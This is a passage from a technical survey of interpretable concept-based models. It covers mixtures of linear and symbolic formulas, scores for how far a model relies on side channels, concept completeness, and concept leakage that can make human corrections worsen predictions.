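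## Mixtures of linear and symbolic formulas

The rules in both memory reasoners join conditions with "and", but many relationships don't fit that form. For example, the horizontal position of a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis et al., ICML 2026) still selects from a fixed list of formulas, but lets the designer choose the kind of formula. In their 2024 paper on the Memory Reasoner, Debot and colleagues had suggested trying this with linear models.

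### How many formulas, and of what form

The model has a concept encoder, a selector and $M$ formulas, which the paper calls experts. The selector reads the input and gives each formula a probability $p(m \mid x)$. The model then draws one formula at random with these probabilities and applies it to the concepts:

$$\hat{y} = f_m(\hat{c}), \qquad m \sim p(m \mid x).$$

A prediction from a single formula is easier to explain than one from the Memory Reasoner's weighted average of rules. But when the selector is unsure, the same photograph can get different answers on different runs. For a task with many classes, each expert is a set of formulas, one per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

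The number of formulas and their form define a plane on which most earlier task predictors have a place.

| Form | One formula | A fixed list | A new formula for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | CBM with a linear layer | Linear mixture | LICEM |
| Logic rule | Memory Reasoner with one rule | Memory Reasoner | Deep Concept Reasoner |
| Algebraic formula found by search | Symbolic mixture with $M = 1$ | Symbolic mixture | none |
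| Neural network | CBM with a neural network | Mixture of neural networks | none |

The CEM is not on the plane because its task predictor operates on vectors instead of concept scores. De Santis and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two columns with the weight of "brown underparts" in predicting the crested auklet, a seabird. In LICEM, the linear model for text, this weight varies continuously around zero from one photograph to the next. In a linear mixture with $M = 2$, it can take only two values, and a person can inspect both before anyone uses the model.

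### Training the two versions

The linear mixture stores $M$ sets of weights. The first round of training fits these weights, the encoder and the selector jointly, with a small penalty on large weights. The second round sets weights below 0.000001 to zero and fine-tunes the others. The threshold is so low that it removes almost no weights. With 112 concepts and 200 bird species, on average about 22,350 of the 22,400 weights in a set remained.

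The symbolic mixture can't learn its formulas directly, because training by small adjustments can't turn a plus sign into a sine. It therefore learns in three stages:

1. Small neural networks stand in for the formulas, and the whole model trains as usual.
2. For each network, a search program called PySR looks for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs on the examples the selector sends to it. The program keeps 40 populations of 60 candidate formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best.
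3. The formulas replace the networks. Training then adjusts their constants, along with the encoder and selector, but leaves their structure alone.

The user's list of permitted operations is not used until the second stage, so someone who wants formulas without sines can repeat the search with the same encoder and selector instead of training a new model. However, the search is slow, especially with many concepts or many permitted operations.

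### What the approximation results promise

Let $f$ be the true relationship between $n$ concepts and the label, and suppose that $f$ is continuous and each concept lies between $a$ and $b$. The first result states that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a model $f^*$ with

$$\max_c |f(c) - f^*(c)| < \varepsilon,$$

and that there are two ways to build it. One is a single formula made of additions, multiplications and a suitable curved function, such as a sigmoid. This is the standard theorem about neural networks with the network written out as a formula, so the formula may be enormously long. The other is a list of linear formulas, each covering its own region of concept values. A designer can therefore get accuracy from longer formulas or from more of them.

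The second result puts a number on this. If $M$ polynomials of degree $k$ divide the space of concept values into equal regions, then

$$\max_c |f(c) - f^*(c)| \le C \left(\frac{b-a}{M^{1/n}}\right)^{k+1} \lVert f^{(k+1)} \rVert,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the last factor measures how sharply $f$ bends. Linear formulas have $k = 1$, so their bound shrinks as $M^{-2/n}$.

The 2 in the exponent appears because halving the width of the regions quarters the error. For example, with one concept and $f(c) = c^2$ between 0 and 1, a straight line joining the ends is off by 0.25 in the middle, while two lines that meet on the curve at $c = 0.5$ are off by at most 0.0625. The $n$ appears because halving the width in every direction splits each region into two with one concept, four with two and $2^n$ with $n$.

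Halving the bound requires $2^{n/2}$ times as many formulas, where $n$ is the number of concepts. With 2 concepts, a reader who had four formulas to check now has eight, each with three numbers in it. With 10 concepts, four formulas become 128, with 1,408 numbers in all. Halving the bound again requires 4,096 formulas with about 45,000 numbers, which is more than anyone will read.

The bound is an upper limit, and the real error may be much lower. If the relationship is linear, one formula is enough however many concepts there are. The bound also assumes a smooth relationship between continuous concepts, so it is of little use for birds described by yes-or-no attributes. It fits the pendulum experiment reasonably well, where the two concepts are the angles of the pendulum and of a lamp. The average error of the linear mixture fell from 3.04 with one formula to 1.74, 1.15, 0.91 and 0.72 with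 two to five. This decrease is close to $1/M$, the bound's rate for two concepts.

### Recovering known formulas

In four of the datasets, the label is a number given by a known formula. Besides the pendulum, these are images of simple shapes (dSprites-Exp), pictures of two digits with an arithmetic sign between them (MNIST-Arithm), and word problems containing three numbers (MAWPS). The pendulum and dSprites-Exp have one true formula each, while MNIST-Arithm and MAWPS have four each. In MNIST-Arithm the digits are concepts but the sign is not, so the selector has to recognise the sign and choose between adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

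The table gives the mean absolute error when the number of formulas matches the true number in the dataset. In the last column, De Santis and colleagues supplied the true formulas.

| Dataset | Standard network | LICEM | Linear mixture | Symbolic mixture | True formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.14 | 0.77 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| dSprites-Exp | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-Arithm | 2.12 | 1.55 | 2.74 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
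| MAWPS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 2.63 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

On the pendulum, the search found the true formula, $8.00 \sin\theta + 10.00$. With a single formula, the linear mixture can only fit a straight line to the sine curve. More formulas can improve the fit, but then the selector has to select which part of the curve applies, even though the angle alone determines the answer. This fits Debot and Marra's argument that a task predictor too simple for its task has to rely on its side channel even when the concepts are complete.

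Correct formulas don't guarantee accurate predictions. On MNIST-Arithm, the model with the true formulas did worse than the standard network. The model's encoder was off by about 0.9 per digit on average, and multiplying or dividing can turn a small misreading into a large error.

It is less clear how reliably the search finds the right formula. De Santis and colleagues measure this with tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one formula into another. They report a distance of 0.00 for the pendulum in their main results, but 7.02, with an uncertainty of 10.90, in an appendix. The formulas in the appendix also averaged 10.6 parts, whereas the true one has 6. The search probably succeeded in some runs and not in others.

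### Where logic rules fail

The classification experiments used AwA2, CUB and CIFAR-10. The reduced versions keep nine concepts for AwA2 and seven groups of attributes for CUB.

| Task accuracy | AwA2 | AwA2, reduced | CUB | CUB, reduced | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 97.6% | 97.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 26.0% | 96.6% | 19.8% | 61.5% | 17.2% |
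| Memory Reasoner, up to 5 rules | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear, $M = 1$ (a CBM) | 97.6% | 74.2% | 68.6% | 54.6% | 81.5% |
| Linear mixture, $M = 5$ | 97.5% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 69.1% | 85.6% |
| Symbolic mixture, $M = 5$ | 97.2% | 96.9% | 69.7% | 70.9% | 85.3% |

De Santis and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the concepts to test whether long rules explain the rule-based models' failures on the full CUB and on CIFAR-10. As the subsets grew, the rule-based models became less accurate and the linear ones more accurate.

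The encoder's accuracy matters as much as the number of concepts. The Memory Reasoner reached 96.5% on AwA2 even with 85 concepts, and the encoder's accuracy per concept was 99.5% there, compared with 95.1% on CUB and 78.5% on CIFAR-10. If errors are independent, the encoder gets every concept right for about 68% of AwA2 images but only 0.4% of CUB images. Logic rules can therefore work with many concepts if the encoder is almost never wrong.

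Adding formulas helps most when concepts are missing. On the reduced AwA2, a second set of linear formulas raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%, and further sets added nothing. On the complete AwA2, one set was enough. On the reduced CUB, the linear mixture stayed 12 points behind the standard network. A mixture of five neural networks reached 77.2% there, so the linear form accounts for much of the gap.

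The symbolic version has little to offer when concepts are yes-or-no. One of its published formulas, for the Laysan albatross, contains the product

$$(\text{olive} - 1.51)(\text{olive} + 0.37),$$

where "olive" is 1 if the bird's upper tail is olive and 0 if it isn't. The product is −0.70 for an olive tail and −0.56 otherwise, so a single weight and a constant would do the same job.

### Corrections and users' vocabularies

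De Santis and colleagues tested concept interventions on slightly noisy inputs. On the four numerical datasets, the symbolic mixture's error fell almost to zero once every concept was correct. On the classification datasets, the linear mixture responded best among the models with a fixed list. The researchers suggest that each version works best where its form matches the real relationship. This is plausible, because correcting a concept helps little if the formula that uses it is wrong. When the inputs were half noise, the symbolic mixture still recovered, while LICEM's error started near 100 and remained high even after every concept was corrected.

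If the selector takes a multiplication sign for a plus, correcting the digits to 3 and 4 still gives 7 instead of 12.

To test adaptation, they invented three users who accept different operations and repeated the search for each.

| Permitted operations | Pendulum, error | Pendulum, nodes | MAWPS, error | MAWPS, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 3.80 | 3 | 2.73 | 4 |
| The same and multiplication | 2.12 | 19 | 1.29 | 24 |
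| The same, sine, exponential and others | 0.46 | 6 | 1.36 | 24 |
| Neural networks, for comparison | 0.46 | 706 | 1.05 | 3,592 |

The word problems need only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so further operations don't help. For the pendulum, a user without trigonometry gets a formula three times as long with more than four times the error. Such a user would be better off with the linear mixture, which needs only addition and multiplication and had an error of 0.72 with five formulas. Repeating the search alone can't produce that solution, because it keeps a selector that was trained with neural networks. A network can follow the whole sine curve, so training didn't require the selector to split the curve into nearly straight pieces.

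### What the node count leaves out

The paper's main measure of readability is the number of "nodes" in the table, which counts every concept, constant and operation across all the formulas. The true pendulum formula, $8\sin\theta + 10$, has six nodes: the angle, two constants, a sine, a multiplication and an addition. The linear formula $2.36\,\theta - 0.004\,\varphi + 10.01$ has eight, so it counts as harder to read, even for someone who doesn't know what a sine is. De Santis and colleagues assume that users understand every symbol, but they also report a variant in which functions such as sine count double. The true formula then has seven nodes, still fewer than the linear one.

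The published totals also don't seem to cover every formula. One set of linear formulas for AwA2 has 12,847 nodes, so five sets should have about 64,000, but the reported figure is 14,437. The count presumably includes only formulas that produced a prediction. An auditor can't ignore the others, since the model might use them on a new photograph. Even for a familiar photograph, explaining why the model chose "squirrel" over "rabbit" requires both formulas. The totals for the Memory Reasoner are even harder to accept. With one rule per animal, it was 95.3% accurate on AwA2, yet the counted rules contain only 78 conditions, fewer than two for each of the 50 animals. Size comparisons between rules and linear formulas are therefore weak evidence about which is easier to read.

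A total is also the wrong measure for someone who wants to understand one decision. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026; a different De Santis) proposes the Number of Contributing Concepts, which measures sparsity for each decision. The total suits a regulator approving a model, who has to read the whole list, while the per-decision measure suits a doctor with one patient, who needs only the part that applied.

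The most serious omission from the node count is the selector, a neural network that contributes no nodes. If the list contained only constants, such as "always crow" and "always raven", the selector would make the entire decision. Yet by node count this would be the most readable model of all, because each constant has one node, the smallest possible size.

### The four criteria

De Santis and colleagues did not rate their model on the four criteria. Their first approximation result concerns the path from concepts to label, so it doesn't make the model a universal classifier. The list of constants does, provided that it is long enough. Two constant formulas suffice for a yes-or-no label, and 200 sets suffice for 200 species. With fewer sets and hard concepts there is a ceiling, because birds with the same concept profile can receive at most $M$ different labels:

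$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_c P(c) \times (\text{the sum of the } M \text{ largest values of } P(y \mid c)).$$

Two sets are enough to separate crows from ravens if they share a profile. If the only concept is "black wings", five sets can distinguish at most ten species. The models in the experiments had no more than five sets, so none of those trained on CUB was universal.

The mixture partly meets the criterion of interpretable predictions. A person can follow the chosen formula but not how the model chose it, which De Santis and colleagues list as a limitation. How much this matters depends on the formulas. On MNIST-Arithm, a user who is told that the model multiplied can check the sign in the picture. On the reduced AwA2, choosing between two sets of weights made a difference of 23 percentage points, and neither set has a name that would let a user check the choice. A short list of formulas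 limits how much information can pass through the selector unseen, since choosing between two sets conveys at most one bit and choosing among five conveys at most about 2.3 bits.

Concept interventions are not expressive, for the same reason as in a CBM. The mixture does best on model interventions, where it should be rated at least as high as the Memory Reasoner. A person can restrict the operations, change a weight or write a whole formula, and supplying the true formulas lowered the error on all four numerical datasets compared with the symbolic mixture. Linear formulas also allow simple proofs. Within one set, let the crow's score minus the raven's be $d_0 + \sum_j d_j c_j$. For yes-or-no concepts, its largest possible value is $d_0$ plus all the positive $d_j$. If this value is still negative when "black wings" is fixed at 0, that set can never score "crow" above "raven" for a bird without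 black wings. If every other set passes the same check, the guarantee holds for the whole model.

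## How much predictions depend on information outside the concepts

Reading every formula in a mixture doesn't show how often the selector, rather than the concepts, determines the answer. It is similarly unclear how much a CEM's predictions depend on its vectors, or a hybrid CBM's on its unnamed neurons. In October 2025, Debot and Marra proposed a way to measure how much any model with a side channel relies on it, and a training penalty that reduces this reliance.

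### A common framework

Debot and Marra describe all these models with the same three parts. A concept encoder maps the photograph $x$ to concepts $c$, a side-channel predictor maps it to some further quantity $z$, and a task predictor combines the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z).$$

Many models compute a single value of $c$ and of $z$, so the sum has only one term. $z$ can take almost any form. In the Memory Reasoner, it is the choice of rule. Debot and Marra count the rule selector as a side channel because concept labels tie "black wings" to a human meaning during training, but nothing ties "use rule 2" to one.

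The researchers tested five architectures. The linear residual model is their own variant of the concept residual model and replaces the neural network with a linear layer.

| Model | What the side channel carries | Task predictor | What the predictor can compute from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | an embedding | neural network | any function |
| CEM | two vectors per concept | neural network | any function |
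| Linear residual model | an embedding | linear layer | linear functions |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | each concept's role and relevance | the resulting rule | a single rule |
| Memory Reasoner | the choice of rule | the chosen rule | a single rule, or all its rules combined |

A single rule can express no more than a linear layer can. For example, "black wings and no white belly" is the same as $c_1 - c_2 > 0.5$, where $c_1$ is "black wings" and $c_2$ is "white belly".

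### Switching the side channel off

In bottleneck mode, the model replaces $p(z \mid x)$, the side channel's distribution given the photograph, with a fixed distribution $p(z)$. It changes nothing else, so two photographs can receive different predictions only if their concepts differ. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the model switches to this mode.

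Suppose a model predicts "crow" when $c + z > 1$, where $c$ is 1 for black wings and $z$ is a single unnamed number. Its ten test photographs show four crows, two ravens and four gulls. The average of $z$ over the ten is 0.16, and bottleneck mode uses this value for all of them.

| Photographs | $c$ | $z$ | Normal prediction | Prediction in bottleneck mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crows | 1 | 0.6 | crow (1.6) | crow (1.16) |
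| 2 ravens | 1 | −0.4 | not crow (0.6) | crow (1.16) |
| 4 gulls | 0 | 0 | not crow (0) | not crow (0.16) |

Eight predictions stay the same, so the score is 80%. The side channel also affects the totals for the crows, but the score doesn't reflect this because the label doesn't change.

A score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored the concepts completely could still score 60%. In bottleneck mode, such a model would give one constant answer, and if that answer were "not crow", it would match six of the ten normal predictions. The problem is worse on MNIST-Addition, where the model gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 19 possible sums and only one sum is correct. A bottleneck mode that always answered "no" would match an accurate model on 18 of the 19. Debot and Marra therefore count a pair of digits as unchanged only if all 19 answers stay the same.

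The score is an estimate from a test set, and Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound its error. With $n$ independent samples, the chance that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. They state that an observed score of 60% on 1,000 samples gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This is a mistake. Setting the bound to 0.05 gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}} \approx 0.043,$$

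so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points requires about 4,600 samples. The guarantee also covers only new data from the same source as the test set.

### Why a readable predictor may need the side channel

A side channel that adds a lot of accuracy must change a lot of predictions. If the model has accuracy $a$ normally and $b$ in bottleneck mode, the two modes disagree on at least $a - b$ of the inputs, so

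$$\text{score} \le 1 - (a - b).$$

With nine concepts on AwA2, the model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a hard CBM. If its bottleneck mode did no better than the hard CBM, its score on this criterion would be at most about 76%. When the concepts are incomplete, then, improving accuracy means losing some interpretability.

Debot and Marra's XOR example shows that a simple task predictor can pay this price even when the concepts are complete. From the two concepts alone, a linear layer gets at most three of the four combinations right, so the side channel supplies two further features:

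$$z_1 = c_1 \text{ and not } c_2, \qquad z_2 = c_2 \text{ and not } c_1.$$

The linear layer then gives both concepts a weight of zero and predicts "yes" if $z_1 + z_2 > 0.5$, which is always correct. In bottleneck mode, $z_1 + z_2$ is constant, so the model makes the same prediction for all four concept combinations. If the combinations are equally common, its accuracy is 50%.

Other weights make better use of the concepts. Suppose a single neuron $z$ is 1 when both concepts are true and 0 otherwise, and the model answers "yes" if $c_1 + c_2 - 3z > 0.5$. This also solves XOR. With $z$ fixed at 0, the rule becomes "at least one concept is true", which agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations, or 75%. By the inequality above, no perfectly accurate linear model can do better.

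A weakness of this measure is that the score depends on the replacement value as well as on the model. If $z$ is fixed at its average of 0.25 instead of 0, the model in the example outputs "yes" only when both concepts are true. It then agrees with its normal predictions on one combination out of four, and its score drops from 75% to 25%.

A linear layer is preferable to a neural network only if it can express the relationship between the concepts and the label.

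### Penalising reliance during training

Counting changed labels gives training no gradient to follow, so Debot and Marra penalise the difference between the probabilities in the two modes. Training maximises

$$\sum_i \Big[\log p(y_i \mid c_i, x_i) + \alpha \log p(c_i \mid x_i) - \beta\, D_i\Big],$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between the normal prediction and the bottleneck prediction for example $i$. If the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.6 in bottleneck mode, one suitable distance is simply 0.3. The weight $\beta$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for independence.

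The experiments used MNIST-Addition and CelebA, and only MNIST-Addition has concepts that suffice for its task. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young and attractive from the other attributes. All five architectures used hard concepts, and Debot and Marra tried twelve penalty weights as well as no penalty.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. This included the concept residual model and the CEM on MNIST-Addition, even though their neural networks could have computed the sum from the digits. Ordinary training doesn't penalize use of the side channel, so a model uses it even when it could predict from the concepts alone.

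On MNIST-Addition, the penalty made these two models accurate and nearly independent of their side channels, so they worked much like CBMs. The three readable models on that task were either accurate but almost entirely dependent on the side channel, or dependent only on the concepts but very inaccurate. The trade-off was more gradual on CelebA, where a designer could choose a balance between accuracy and dependence on the side channel.

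The size of the improvement is uncertain. Debot and Marra fixed the side channel at its average for models trained without the penalty, but at a value learned during training for models trained with it. As the XOR example shows, an average can give a much lower score than a better-chosen constant. Their curves also include only the best configurations, so a single training run could easily do worse. But the penalised models' high scores don't depend on this comparison and are good evidence that the penalty works.

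Debot and Marra compared the most accurate linear residual models on CelebA with and without the penalty. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed neurons. Adding it shifted the large weights to concepts such as "gray hair" and sharply raised the concepts' share of the total weight.

Weights alone can be misleading, though, because an unnamed neuron has no fixed scale. A neuron with the value 20 and a weight of 0.1 adds 2 to the total, twice as much as a concept that is present and has a weight of 1. The independence score avoids this problem because it compares predictions.

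The penalty also made the models respond more strongly to concept interventions, presumably because a model that relies less on the side channel has to rely more on the concepts.

### Why the Memory Reasoner fell short

The Memory Reasoner should have avoided the trade-off in the other readable models. In bottleneck mode, Debot and Marra let it apply all its rules at once and predict "yes" if any of them holds. With enough rules, this can represent any function of the concepts. XOR, for example, needs only the two rules "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first".

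In practice, the model did not learn such rules on MNIST-Addition. Debot and Marra then trained decision trees on the true digits and sums, put the rules from the best tree into the rulebook, and let the model learn three more rules for each label. This version was almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its selector, so the rulebook's format did not cause the earlier failure.

It is less clear that the original rule learning was at fault. In 2024, the Memory Reasoner found every true rule on MNIST-Addition with a regulariser that made rules resemble their examples. In the 2025 experiments, Debot and Marra set the regulariser's hyperparameter to zero, which presumably switched it off. They also gave the model's selector the images, whereas in 2024 it had received only the predicted digits. Either change could explain the failure, and an experiment with the regulariser switched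 on would have helped to identify the cause.

### How much the concepts leave out

An earlier measure compares the information in the concepts with the information in the photograph. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined the completeness score as

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Suppose crows, ravens, gulls and egrets are equally common, and the only concept is "black wings". Knowing the concept narrows four species to two, which is one bit of information. If the photograph identifies the species exactly, it supplies two bits, so the completeness score is 1/2.

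To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a hard concept-based model with a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables. They then train a small network to guess those variables from the concepts alone. Finally, they compare the label predictions made with the guesses to those made with the real variables, which shows how much the photograph adds beyond the concepts.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score between 0 and 15 from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". As they trained with more groups of concepts, completeness rose to 1 on both datasets. On CUB, it reached 1 while adding more of the true concepts still improved the accuracy of species predictions. They suggest that some labels describe features that can't be seen in the photograph, such as the colour of a belly. Such a concept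 helps to identify the bird when someone supplies it, but a model can't get it from the photograph. A completeness score of 1 therefore means that the photograph adds no information about the species beyond the concepts, even if the concepts don't fully determine the species.

Havasi and colleagues also present the score as a way to see how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra object to this use because a model can depend on a side channel that contains no extra information. In the XOR task, for example, the two concepts determine the label, so completeness is 1, yet the linear model with two unnamed neurons uses neither concept.

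Debot and Marra also considered using a network like Havasi and colleagues' in bottleneck mode, so that $z$ would depend on the concepts instead of being constant. The linear model would then solve XOR in that mode and score 100%. They rejected this option because it puts an opaque network between the concepts and the label, which is a good reason if the aim is to interpret the predictor. But the constant version is misleading as a test of whether information from outside the concepts drives the predictions, since on XOR no such information exists.

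The two scores are therefore more useful together. If completeness and independence are both low, the designer probably needs to add concepts. If completeness is high but independence is low, the concepts are sufficient, and the model either needs a more expressive task predictor or uses the side channel unnecessarily. Retraining the model with the penalty would show which explanation is right.

### Methods that encourage concept use

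Other methods try to make a model use its concepts more without directly penalising the side channel. Dropout sets the side channel to zero in randomly chosen training batches, so that the task predictor has to predict without it. In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train a concept-only classifier to be as accurate as possible, then freeze it and train a side channel to correct its output.

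Debot and Marra tried both on the concept residual model with CelebA. Dropout raised the independence score only as far as it could without losing accuracy, and the version based on the method of Shang and colleagues raised it only slightly. The second result is unsurprising because nothing limits the size of the side channel's correction. If the concepts favour "young" by 0.4 and the side channel subtracts 3, the prediction changes however well the concept part was trained.

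However, the comparison leaves out half of Shang and colleagues' method. Their side channel consists of unnamed directions in CLIP's image representation. They replace these one at a time with new directions, trained to move closer to the names in a large list of candidate concepts, until no unnamed directions remain. This could remove the side channel if each new direction measures the concept it is named after.

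Another approach is to keep information about the concepts out of the side channel. Debot and Marra argue that this is not sufficient, because the side channel could still carry other information about the label, and not necessary, because a predictor can ignore the side channel whatever it contains. Separation can also do harm. If the concepts are complete, a Memory Reasoner whose selector had no information about them would have to choose its rules more or less at random.

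### What counts as a concept

Debot and Marra tested only image datasets, but a related measure exists for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that scores each possible next token by adding contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. The paper defines "concept contribution" as the share of the total absolute size of these contributions that comes from the named and unnamed concepts. If the three contributions are 3, 4 and −1, the share is 7/8. Steerling-8B averaged 0.876.

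This figure is easy to misread because it counts the unnamed concepts as concepts. The model learns these without labels and has three times as many of them as named ones. Under Debot and Marra's definition, they belong to the side channel, so the share in the example would fall from 7/8 to 3/8. Madsen and colleagues also measure the size of each contribution, not its effect on the choice of token. A residual contribution of 1 can change which token is chosen when the best token leads by 0.5, but it matters little when the lead is 5.

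The independence score treats all side channels as equally opaque. If a selector chooses to multiply two digits, a user can check that choice against the sign in the picture, but a user can't check an embedding of 256 unnamed numbers. The two models still get the same score if switching off their side channels changes the same share of predictions. The score is best for comparing versions of one architecture and is a poor basis for ranking a rule-based model against a CEM.

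The score also covers only information that bypasses the concepts through a side channel. A CBM has no side channel, so it always scores 100%, however much information its soft concept scores leak. Debot and Marra avoided this problem in their experiments by using hard concepts.

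## Leakage and corrections that make predictions worse

In a CBM with soft scores, the score for "black wings" can also reflect the species or beak shape, and a correction overwrites this information too. If scores leak in this way, a true correction can produce a wrong prediction, even though Koh and colleagues proposed corrections to make predictions more accurate.

### Two kinds of leakage in one score

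Suppose four species are equally common, and a model gives "black wings" these scores:

| Bird | True "black wings" | Score for "black wings" | True "thick beak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Gull | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Egret | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the right value, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the true concept gives one bit of information about the species, while the score gives two, because it identifies the species exactly. This is leakage about the label, $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, where $\hat{C}_i$ is the score for concept $i$. The score also reveals whether the beak is thick, although the true wing colour gives no information about the beak. This is leakage between concepts, $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$.

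A task predictor could answer "crow" when the "black wings" score is above 0.94 and "raven" when it is between 0.5 and 0.94, and it would get both birds right. If a user then sees that a raven's wings are black and sets the score to 1, the prediction changes from "raven" to "crow". The new prediction is wrong even though the model had correctly scored the wings as black and the user's correction was accurate.

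*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats leakage about the label as useful if the concepts are incomplete and a designer can control the leakage, but it treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. The second judgement is a little too strong, because if the encoder misses a thick beak, information about the beak in the "black wings" score may still keep the prediction correct. Avoiding leakage between concepts is still a sensible rule for anyone who wants to change one concept in isolation.

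### The findings of 2021

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage by training knee X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, while a predictor given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The predicted concept was therefore more useful than the true one, which is possible only if its neuron held other information about the knee. With all ten concepts, the predictor given the true values did better, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.42 for the joint model.

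Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even under independent training. They suspect that the saliency methods may partly explain these results. CUB's species-wide labels are another likely cause.

Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained without the label. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. A second network, given only the two concept scores, told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, when it should have done no better than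 guessing. It could do this because a score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, "4" and "not 4", and that distance differs from one kind of digit to another.

In another test, the label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of the signs. Someone who knows those two signs has to guess whenever they differ, which limits the area under the ROC curve to 0.875. A jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about the third number. Each score predicted that number's sign with an area of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding a spare neuron for the missing concept didn't help, because the neuron didn't consistently learn it and the named scores still leaked.

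Rounding the scores prevents this leakage in these examples. But Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images, so rounding doesn't guarantee that the concepts together carry only what their names suggest.

### A bottleneck that isn't one

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each neuron to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from storing other information. A neuron could even encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective.

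To measure this, they withheld some known attributes from training and tested how much the trained model's neurons revealed about them. The "leaked" columns below give the share of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that the neurons remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. In MPI3D, which contains images of objects on a robot arm, the withheld attribute is the arm's horizontal position.

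| Model | MPI3D, leaked | MPI3D, task accuracy | CIFAR-10, leaked | CIFAR-10, task accuracy | CUB, leaked | CUB, task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, light penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
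| Minimal CBM, heavy penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On CUB and CIFAR-10, the CBM retained about as much withheld information as a network trained without concepts. It even retained information that was useless for the task, including enough to reduce uncertainty about the arm's vertical position by 7.4%.

The minimal CBM is meant to remedy leakage by adding a penalty that pulls each neuron towards 3 if its concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Crows and ravens would then both get a value near 3 for "black wings", so the task predictor could no longer tell them apart by this score. The targets also provide the values to use when correcting a concept. An ordinary CBM has no right value for a correction, because the neuron also encodes information beyond the concept.

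The penalty left concept accuracy almost unchanged. On MPI3D it removed all the leakage and task accuracy collapsed, so most of the CBM's apparent success there had come from information outside the concepts. On CIFAR-10 it removed very little leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is hard on varied images.

In the paper's experiments, where the concepts were informative, correcting several of them sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error. Minimal CBMs with a light or medium penalty gained the most from corrections. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, all the models responded to corrections about equally well. This pattern supports the paper's explanation that leakage causes corrections to make predictions worse.

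### Scores for leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, and one of its concepts is the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept records. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the grade's score, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases those signs, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

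They measure leakage about the label for each concept as

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with four birds, this is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar score for leakage between concepts compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

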